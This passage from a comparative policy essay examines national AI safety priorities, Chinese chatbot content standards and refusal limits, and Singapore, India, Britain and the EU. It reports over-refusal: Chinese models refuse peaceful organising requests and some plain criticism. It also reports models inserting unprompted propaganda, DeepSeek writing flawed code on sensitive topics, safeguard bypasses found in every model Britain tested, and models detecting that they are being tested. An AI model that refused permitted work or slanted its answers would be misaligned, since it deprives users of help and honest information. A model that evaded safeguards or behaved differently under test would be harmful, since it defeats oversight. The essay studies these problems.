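Britain and the EU are the obvious counterexample. Britain tests models for dangerous abilities and the EU regulates the most powerful ones, although American companies own most of the leading laboratories. Britain is the weaker counterexample of the two because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though Alphabet owns it.

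We could defend the capability explanation by counting the models a government can examine instead of those its own companies build. A British official can learn from an American model if the developer grants access. But the revised explanation no longer predicts that countries behind the frontier will start late, since they could start as soon as a dangerous model exists anywhere, provided they can get access and afford the staff.

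Chinese experts also became concerned about catastrophic risks before Chinese models caught up. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) dates the change to the period after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Until then, "AI safety" in China had mostly meant content control. Senior academics with government ties then began to talk about catastrophic risks, including loss of control, while Chinese leaders believed their country had fallen behind. A foreign model was enough to start the discussion, but regular testing by companies seems to depend more on their having a capable model of their own and on someone insisting that they test it.

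### What each explanation predicts

The explanations disagree most about what happens after a change. The table gives each in its simple form, before any rescue.

| | Strategy | Political system | Model capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts political content rules? | Countries where mass use of AI causes complaints about content | Governments that already control speech | No clear prediction |
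| Who invests in reliability? | Deployment-first countries | No clear prediction | Developers whose models are good enough for important tasks |
| Who tests for catastrophic risks? | Frontier-first countries | Countries where independent experts can press for it | Developers near dangerous thresholds, in any country |
| What if a country changes strategy? | Its safety priorities change too | Little changes | Little changes until its models improve |
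| What if a country catches up? | Little changes while the strategy stays the same | Little changes | Tests for dangerous abilities become routine |

The political explanation says little about reliability, since factory owners under any government want machines that work, and the capability explanation does not account for why a chatbot should avoid a political subject. The political explanation could be right about content control and the capability explanation about catastrophic risks.

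A country's political system may also influence its strategy. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a state that plans energy, computing, chips and talent, then invites companies to compete within the conditions it has created. A government with these powers can set a national target for AI use and expect provinces to pursue it. If China's political system led it to choose a deployment-first strategy, it is hard to separate the effects of the two on its safety priorities.

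### Why a few countries cannot settle it

A simple model shows the statistical problem. Let Y be the amount of catastrophic-risk work in a country. Let S be 1 for a frontier-first strategy and 0 for a deployment-first one, P be 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise, and C be 1 for a country with frontier developers and 0 for one without. If the effects simply add up, then

Y = k + sS + pP + cC

where k is the starting level and s, p and c are the effects of strategy, political system and capability.

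The United States scores 1 on strategy, political system and capability, so its Y is k + s + p + c. China before it caught up scores 0 on all three, so its Y is k, and the difference between the two is s + p + c. If that difference is 6 units, the data fit equally well whether strategy accounts for all 6, capability accounts for all 6, or each of the three causes contributes 2.

If we add a democracy that has a deployment-first strategy and no frontier developers, its Y is k + p, so comparing it with China gives p. Comparing it with the United States gives only s + c, which still combines strategy and capability. Ten more countries of the same kind would improve the estimate of p but could not separate s from c. To separate them, we need a country that has frontier developers but puts deployment first, or one that aims for the frontier but has not reached it.

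Such countries are rare, because a government's position in the race affects which strategy looks sensible. More than 60 countries had published AI strategies by 2025, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), but very few have developers at the frontier. The effects may also interact. For example, capability might matter more where researchers can publish unfavorable findings about a model, and allowing for that would add another unknown.

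Countries also copy one another, so eight countries provide less evidence than eight independent experiments would. Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. If two governments adopt similar rules because one copied the other, the similarity is weak evidence about what caused the first to act.

### Comparisons within one country

Following one country over time avoids some of these problems. In the model, if China's political system and strategy stay the same, its Y after catching up is k + c. Subtracting its earlier Y of k leaves c, the effect of capability. Early signs suggest that capability does have an effect. In 2026, with AI Plus in force, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of one Chinese model and limits on the cyber abilities of another. But capability was not the only thing that had changed.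 By then, Chinese developers could also see what American models were doing, and the Chinese and American governments were discussing AI.

China's content rules have also changed over time. The Carnegie Endowment divides the years since 2017 into four periods as policy swung between control and growth, with tighter control when leaders felt technologically strong. In April 2023, after the shock of ChatGPT, the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was milder. The political system had not changed, so it cannot explain why the rules became easier to meet.

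The division into four periods makes the pattern look tidier than it is. The CAC punished Toutiao in 2018, in the middle of a period that the Carnegie Endowment describes as having minimal regulation. Until 2025, China's economy was also strong when its leaders felt technologically confident and weak when they did not, so the effects of the two are hard to separate even within one country. Leaders may have relaxed the rules in 2023 because youth unemployment had reached 21.3%, regardless of what they thought of ChatGPT.

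In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required safety testing by prominent AI developers, and Trump revoked it in 2025. The change of party predicts this reversal, but none of the three explanations does in its simple form, because both administrations wanted to beat China, the political system was the same and models were improving. A defender of the strategy explanation might answer that the goal had changed too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Biden officials who feared that China would reach AGI first, and Trump officials who defined victory as getting the world to use American technology.

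Trump's June 2026 order on cyber tests also fits the strategy explanation, but it is easier to interpret because the models' capability had changed while the administration and its aim had stayed the same.

Comparing companies within one country holds national strategy and political system constant, so neither can account for the large differences that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found among American developers. Meta had a fairly comprehensive safety framework, though the index's reviewers thought its trigger for action was too high. xAI's framework had numerical thresholds but covered few risks and did not explain what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. Model capability might explain some of these differences, but so could a company's leadership, customers or hiring.

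China has even more companies to compare. War on the Rocks counts about 5,100 in AI, and the provinces back rival developers. If those developers reach similar capabilities but test for different dangers, something below the level of national policy must explain the difference.

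## How China controls what AI systems say

Any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to follow the same content rules, though developers may test for different dangerous abilities. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, two years before AI Plus. They don't cover a factory that builds a model only for its own engineers. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, supplies the technical detail. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the committee's documents as supporting the Measures with more specific and practical requirements.

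### A chatbot's path to the public

A Chinese company that wants to launch a general chatbot must get its training data from lawful sources, under Article 7 of the Measures. The procedure is set out in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Before collecting data from a source, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, it must not use that source. After collection, it samples the data again, with the same limit, and then filters all of it using keywords, classification models and human checks. An assessor who reads at least 4,000 items of each data type by hand should find at least 96% of them clean. The company may use foreign data if it combines them "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard gives no ratio.

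This screening limits what the model can learn. Staff then label examples that teach it how to respond, and a reviewer must approve every example meant to make its answers safer.

The next step is a security assessment, which Article 17 of the Measures requires for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise society. That description is broad enough to cover any general chatbot. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, TC260's first set of requirements, published in early 2024, defined what the assessment should check. The company can assess itself or hire an outside body.

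Article 17 also requires the company to file with the authorities. For the provincial and national reviews, the company gives the CAC its assessment report, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Filing works much like a licence, because a public chatbot cannot legally launch without it. A company that builds an app on a model already in the registry can usually register with the local office instead, a lighter procedure that helps firms that only want to add a chatbot to an existing product.

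At launch, the company must explain on its website who the service is for and what its limitations are. It must also label the chatbot's output. Article 12 of the Measures requires labels on generated images and video, and separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text and audio. Output that could confuse the public needs a label that people can see or hear, and files need a hidden label in their metadata. The visible label protects people from mistaking a synthetic video for a real one, while the hidden label identifies the service that made the file, which also helps officials trace content they dislike.

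If a company finds illegal output after launch, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the output, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. The standard also requires the company to have staff monitor the service and to update its keyword lists at least once a week. The company must also monitor its users and suspend service to those who keep entering prohibited material. These duties extend to models that run on a user's phone or computer. The device must check output against a keyword library and keep logs that it can upload or export.

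Article 21 sets out the penalties, mostly by referring to older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, officials can warn the company or order it to correct the problem, and if it refuses, they can suspend the service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the duty to filter content to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and to rules on online content from 2020. Much of the law that applies to websites therefore also applies to chatbots.

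### The 31 risks and the pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on November 1, 2025. It grew out of TC260's 2024 requirements. Its drafters included many of the companies it applies to, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists it as recommended rather than mandatory, but a company that wants to launch a public chatbot can hardly ignore it, because one of the standard's stated purposes is to support filing. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

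The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The last column shows how many questions about each risk a company needs in its main test bank.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
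| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control | 20 |

Only part of the list is political. A British or American regulator would recognise most of the second, third and fourth groups, and the fifth covers reliability. The first group includes both incitement against the state and pornography, so a company's overall score does not show how much of its effort went into political control. The list has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or for loss of control over AI, but Chinese officials address both in their AI Safety Governance Framework.

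The company must keep at least 2,000 questions in the main bank and update it at least monthly. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. For the assessment, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 again for an automated check. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

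A sample of 1,000 questions separates good models from bad ones fairly well. A model that gives unsafe answers to 8% of the questions in the bank would pass about 99% of the time, while one that does so for 12% would pass about 3% of the time. But the pass mark pools all the risks, so a model can do badly on one of them and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 about separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and still be only a quarter of the way to the limit of 100 unsafe answers.

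At a million answers a day, a 10% failure rate would mean 100,000 unsafe answers. The real number should be far lower, because companies write the test questions around the 31 risks, while most users ask about things like homework and recipes. If only one user question in a thousand were as risky as a test question, the same model would give about 100 unsafe answers a day. The pass mark also applies to the model's raw output, before the service's own filters remove anything. Even so, the standard accepts some failures, which suits a government that wants these products on the market but would make it a poor way to control a harm that must never happen.

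### The limit on refusals

A company afraid of punishment can easily protect itself by making its chatbot refuse anything near politics. Officials may punish it for a forbidden answer, while a user who gets an unnecessary refusal can do little more than complain. Lawyers call this collateral censorship, in which a private company blocks more than the state asked for because it risks punishment only for blocking too little.

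The standard also limits how often a model can refuse questions it should answer. A company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers try at least 300 of each. Of the questions tested, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind (285 out of 300) and no more than 5% of the second (15 out of 300). A model that refuses everything would fail the second test, so the company has to train it to tell the two kinds of question apart.

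This helps deployment because a school has little use for a homework assistant that will not discuss Chinese history, and users who meet constant refusals will stop asking. The standard also makes an exception for specialised models. If a hospital model has no need to discuss Chinese customs, for example, its developer can add that subject to the questions the model refuses, which avoids the work of making its answers on the subject acceptable.

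But the concern with refusals predates AI Plus. The 2024 requirements, as translated by CSET, already include a bank of questions for testing refusals, and companies that sell chatbots have their own reasons to want useful ones. The limit on refusals is better read as evidence that Chinese regulators were balancing control against use before the State Council set its adoption targets.

The test questions that a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The answers must still avoid all 31 risks, which include harming the national image. A model that can neither refuse a question about the political system nor criticise the system freely can easily pass by giving the official view, so censorship can take the form of an answer.

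### What the models say

Recent tests partly fit that prediction. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five language versions. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) scored the answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable). DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead.

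They did not always do so. When Ozerov's team asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. The scoring also requires some judgement. An answer counted as favourable if it agreed with official positions, described the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic point of view, or sided with state authority in general. The last of these need not result from Chinese censorship.

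Refusals still matter when a user asks for help with political activity. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed in only one feature. One experiment varied only the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, whereas a model that was cautious about politics in general would have treated all three settings alike.

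Liu and colleagues' other experiment separated criticism from organisation. Refusals depended more on whether a request could help people act together than on whether it was for or against the government. The models tended to refuse even when the proposed action was peaceful and supported the government. This closely matches the pattern that King and colleagues found in deleted social media posts, except that the models also refused some criticism with no organising element, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising. Collateral censorship would produce this result. Liu and colleagues note that their design cannot show whether regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and their developers' choices.

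US government tests show how much the language of a question can matter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, asks models about subjects where the Chinese Communist Party has known talking points and measures the share of those points that their answers agree with. In its most recent evaluation with such a score, from December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. The figures for Spanish and Arabic were minimal.

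Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, slanted the same way, though the gap between languages was much larger in Chinese models. Chinese regulation of developers therefore cannot explain all of the slant. The most likely other source is training data, since much of the Chinese text that any developer can collect comes from state-controlled media. Chinese models were generally less favourable to China when told they worked for a US company or when used as coding agents, so a chat test in Chinese probably overstates the slant that a foreign business customer would encounter.

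It is unclear whether the slant is growing. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says CAISI has found each new Chinese model more closely aligned with the party, but CAISI's published scores do not show this. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model, and CAISI warns against comparing its December figures with those in its first DeepSeek report because it had enlarged the question set in between. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), that first report found that DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did.

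CAISI's later evaluations have covered other subjects. CAISI (2026) measured only capability and cost in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the American frontier, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was about hacking. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China. When it released its first DeepSeek report, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Ozerov's independent results are therefore a useful check on CAISI's measurements, although CAISI's position does not make them wrong.

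A Chinese model's restrictions can be uneven. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a web browser's software as an agent. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI ran a downloaded copy, so Z.ai's own service may have filters that the test missed.

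We would expect these gaps if developers mostly work on the harms that their regulator checks for. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern. People close to the regulators told visitors to the Shanghai AI conference that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. China's leading laboratories generally treated safety as compliance and already found the existing rules burdensome.

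### Political limits outside China

China's filing system does not apply to someone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model in Stockholm, but the model may still have political limits, depending on how the developer built them. A downloaded copy keeps any restrictions trained into its parameters but not a keyword filter that runs on the company's servers. Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight models refused more often when the setting was China, which suggests that at least some of the restriction is in the parameters.

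Developers can remove the official guidance from Chinese models, but not reliably. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on these models struggled to remove it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported a more hopeful case in which a DeepSeek model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a second model that developers had trained on its output said the evidence showed internment. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models were less favourable to China but sometimes returned to the original models' positions.

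The slant also appears on subjects that have little to do with Chinese domestic politics. CEPA reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on Estonian security and found that it hid key information and inserted Chinese propaganda. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* gives an example in which DeepSeek was asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. It acknowledged international concern only vaguely and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". The fear of collective action cannot explain these answers, because they would do nothing to prevent a protest in China. They look more like a by-product of training on official material.

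Content control may also make a product less reliable. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this. A plausible explanation is that training the model to behave differently around certain words also changed its behaviour on tasks unrelated to politics. This would be a defect for a business customer, and an assessor who checks only what the chatbot says about politics would miss it.

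### AI companions and the protection of minors

The newest major content rules deal more with loneliness and childhood than with politics. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on "anthropomorphic AI interaction services", such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It took effect on July 15. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the regulation with its December 2025 draft.

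Article 14 contains the main protections for children. Companies must offer several modes for different age groups, whereas the draft had asked for a single "minor mode". A child under 14 needs a parent's consent to use the service. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner, family member or any other virtual intimate relationship, even if the parents agree. Article 8 bans content for minors that could provoke extreme emotions, encourage bad habits or lead them to copy dangerous behaviour.

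The agencies relaxed much of the rest of the draft. It had covered all human-like AI, but the final version applies only to services that provide continuous emotional interaction, and exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as a user expressing thoughts of suicide. A company with millions of users could not easily keep enough trained staff on call for this. The final version instead calls for the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies also added childcare to the uses they want to encourage, which already included elder care. The government is regulating a product that it wants people to use, since AI Plus promotes AI companions.

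The regulation counts as content control because that category includes the protection of minors. The label well fits Article 8, which governs what the chatbot may say to a child. Article 14 is closer to consumer protection. Like an age limit on alcohol, it restricts who can have the product, so a virtual boyfriend is illegal for a 15-year-old whatever they talk about. The emergency rule resembles a duty of care. To meet it, a company would have to do reliability work, since its system must recognise a suicidal user without raising constant false alarms.

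The political explanation is weakest here. American states have adopted similar protections without China's history of controlling speech, so widespread use and worried parents seem enough to produce such rules under either system. China's political system matters more to how officials could use the rules. Companies must find out users' ages to apply age-tiered modes, and people who confide in companion chatbots reveal a great deal about themselves. Because the same Chinese regulator protects children and polices dissent, age checks that parents welcome can also make it easier to identify who said what to a chatbot.

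## Deployment-first policy outside China

One can't tell from China alone which content rules come from mass use of AI and which come from the political system. Singapore, India, Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea also want AI in wide use, and none of them controls speech as tightly as China. Most of the six have adopted rules on faked images or children's safety online, but none requires chatbots to pass a test of their political answers before launch. India briefly tried something similar in 2024.

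### Singapore

Singapore comes closest to a pure deployment-first strategy. It relies on subsidies, described in Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026), rather than on a target like China's. For two years, companies can deduct 400% of their AI spending from taxable income, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year. At the 17% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that spends the full S$50,000 saves S$34,000, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. Small firms can also claim up to half the cost of approved AI tools. A new committee of ministries oversees AI "missions" in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare.

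Ministers in Singapore treat safety as part of deployment policy. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026), the minister for digital development and information, told visiting scientists that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and might never control the frontier. She wants the country to compete on trust. Businesses and public agencies will build AI into important systems, she argued, only if they are confident that it is reliable, secure and properly governed. The view that adoption needs public trust has led to programmes in Singapore.

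Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs a company launching an AI application with a specialist testing firm. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists lower barriers to adoption among the sandbox's aims. The sandbox grew out of a 2025 pilot in which the AI Verify Foundation, a body that works with the Singapore government, paired 17 companies with 16 testers. By May 2026 it had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One was a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that gives junior doctors guidance on diagnosis, treatment and doses. Another was a Thai company's internal chatbot, which testers had to try in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two, and in Thai written with Roman letters, since a system that works in one may fail in another.

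The sandbox tests the reliability of applications but does not test the foundation models underneath them, so it would not reveal whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Thirty applications is also a small number for a policy that covers the whole economy, and companies that volunteer for testing are probably more careful than most. Companies willing to pay for a test may not know whose results to trust. In May 2026 Teo announced a programme to accredit independent testers.

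Singapore takes a similar approach to agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced Singapore's guidance in January, and the technology regulator, IMDA, revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. In the new version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA asks companies to consider an agent's "action-space" separately from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that can only read a customer database cannot delete the records, however badly it plans, while one that can make payments needs tighter limits.

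Nobody can watch every step of every agent, so IMDA recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Companies can check for it by recording how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves 500 payments in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not reading them. IMDA's framework is only guidance, so careless companies can ignore it. Rajah & Tann's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) reports that a government trial of agents with Google showed promise for public services but also risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy.

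Singapore has also supported safety work that is less clearly a way to sell AI to hospitals. In May 2026 it hosted the meeting that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes, all taking part as individuals. The agenda covers assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society resilient when prevention fails. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions had increased.

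Several of the priorities address catastrophic risks. The contributors want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. They also want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily train it back in. Other priorities suit a deployment-first country better. Casper and Mindermann describe doubts about the reliability and security of agents as a leading obstacle to adoption.

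Singapore has no frontier developers, yet it has helped set the agenda for catastrophic-risk research, which neither the strategy explanation nor the capability explanation predicts in its simple form. But hosting a meeting costs far less than doing the research, and it gives a small country influence with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore is also spending over S$1 billion on public AI research between 2025 and 2030, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). The ministry named "Responsible AI" as one of four priorities for the basic research but announced no separate sum for it.

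Singapore's Online Safety Commission opened on June 29, 2026 to help victims of five kinds of harm, including harassment, stalking and the abuse of intimate images. It can order a platform to disable access to material or restrict an account, and disobeying is a crime (Ministry of Law, *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026*, 2026). It will take up other harms later, including deepfake abuse (Singapore Law Watch, *Singapore's online harms agency to start on June 29*). The process starts with a victim's report, which fits the view that mass use leads to complaints, which lead to rules.

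Singapore's political control of online speech developed separately from its AI policy. A 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to online statements they judge false, and they have used it against opposition politicians. Parliament passed the law about six months before Singapore published its first national AI strategy. The law applies after publication, and Singapore has not extended it into a Chinese-style review of what chatbots say.

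### India

India's adoption policy is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Most of the money is for computing, start-ups, training and applications. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) describes the mission as an attempt to build "sovereign AI", with datasets in more than 22 Indian languages. About 20 crore rupees, or 0.2% of the budget, went to the mission's "safe and trusted AI" component.

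In its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, India's IT ministry decided that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The ministry preferred existing laws, voluntary measures, a national database of AI incidents, and an AI safety institute that works through universities and other partners. It listed loss of control among the risks but proposed no compulsory test for it. A clinic that buys a diagnostic system in India therefore gets advice about reliability but few new legal guarantees.

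India's binding rules are about content. On February 10, 2026, the ministry extended its rules for online platforms to "synthetically generated information", including deepfakes, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The changes took effect ten days later. Platforms must put permanent labels on synthetic material. The largest platforms must also ask users whether their posts are synthetic and use technical tools to check the answers, according to Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). An October 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least a tenth of an image, but the ministry dropped this.

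Widespread use of image generators is enough to explain the labels, which resemble China's, but not the new deadline for removing material. Platforms now have three hours to comply with a court or government order, down from 36, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2026). As DW reported, officials can order the removal of anything illegal under Indian law, on grounds that include national security and public order. The deadline can therefore apply to a political post written entirely by a human as well as to a deepfake.

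Three hours gives a platform's lawyers little time to review an order, let alone contest it. The rules also protect platforms that remove material in compliance with them, while a platform that leaves unlawful material up can lose its legal immunity for users' posts. A cautious company will therefore remove a post before checking whether it is unlawful. Chinese chatbot developers have reason to practise the same collateral censorship, but China discourages excessive censorship by limiting unnecessary refusals, and India has no equivalent limit.

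India came closest to the Chinese system in early 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot had told a user that some experts characterised Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and a minister called the answer a breach of Indian law. About a week later, the IT ministry advised platforms to get government permission before offering undertested or unreliable models to the public. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry withdrew the permission requirement within two weeks.

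As the strategy explanation would predict, a complaint about a popular product prompted this, but the complaint was about how the product described the prime minister. The political explanation also has to account for India's retreat. Chinese regulators softened a draft after objections in 2023 but kept the duty to file before launch, whereas India dropped its version almost at once. India's powers over online content are much older than its AI policy. The ministry issued the 2026 rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026).

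### Britain

Britain has a plan for mass adoption, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, and one of the best-known government institutes for testing catastrophic risks. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan's 50 recommendations, and Keir Starmer's government said it would take all of them forward. Clifford recommended that public bodies look for promising uses of AI, try them quickly and spread the ones that worked. The plan is not purely about deployment, since he also called for 20 times as much public computing power by 2030 and a unit to support British companies at the frontier.

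Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute's forerunner in 2023, before the plan, with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI risks. Its staff study whether models could help with chemical or biological attacks or with hacking, whether safeguards hold, and whether a model could escape human control. By late 2025 they had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, though the work was getting harder. Experts needed about 10 minutes of work to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

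In February 2025, a month after the adoption plan, the British government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Yao interprets the British and American name changes as a retreat from guardrails towards technical standards and risks from international competition. This interpretation is more convincing for the American body than for the British one. When the British government announced the new name, it kept the institute's main focus on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, added a team on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This idea of safety is narrower but still includes catastrophic risks. The institute was still testing frontier models in 2026, including a Chinese one.

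The British government has given less attention to reliability. In September 2025 it published a plan for a market in independent AI assurance, with an £11 million fund. The idea is close to Singapore's, but Britain's model-testing programme is much larger than its assurance work.

Britain controls online content mainly through the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires platforms to remove illegal material and protect children. In January 2026, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X after users made sexualised images of real people with the Grok chatbot and posted them on the platform. In this case, complaints about a widely used AI product led the regulator to act over sexual abuse, not political opinion, under a law that predates the adoption plan.

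Strategy alone does not explain Britain's safety work, because the government kept testing for rare disasters while pursuing mass adoption. Domestic capability explains some of this testing, since Google DeepMind's presence in London gives officials access to people who build frontier models, but the institute also studies many models made elsewhere. Politics explains it a little better. British researchers could warn about AI in public, and ministers hired specialists to investigate. Those specialists then gave the next government a working institute, and keeping it was easier than building one would have been. The institute survived both the change of party in 2024 and the new adoption plan.

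### The European Union

The EU set a numerical target for technology use before China launched AI Plus. Its Digital Decade programme of 2022 aims for at least 75% of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, so a company can count towards the target without using AI. Eurostat found that about 20% of companies with ten or more workers used AI in 2025. The European Commission wants to raise that share with its Apply AI strategy of October 2025. The strategy directs about €1 billion to uses in industry and the public sector and encourages organisations to consider AI first when solving a problem.

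The EU's main safety instrument is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, mostly require reliability work. Companies must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

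The delay is hard to reconcile with the strategy explanation. A government that wants adoption should want reliable systems, yet the EU moved to postpone its main reliability rules while stepping up its promotion of AI. Officials evidently worried more about unclear rules deterring companies than about faulty products doing so. A deployment-first government may well want reliable products without making reliability compulsory, which is also consistent with Singapore's voluntary approach.

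The Act's rules on catastrophic risks took effect on schedule in August 2025. They require developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Before putting a model on the market, companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must examine four risks: cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation of people; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must report the results to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

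Europe has too few developers of its own to explain these rules. The EU has leverage over American models because their makers want to sell to Europeans. Independent experts also had an unusually direct role, since the Commission asked them to lead drafting of the code. The content rules are modest by comparison. The Act requires labels on deepfakes, and Parliament pressed during the 2026 negotiations for a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, but the Act contains nothing like China's list of political offences for chatbots.

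### Japan and South Korea

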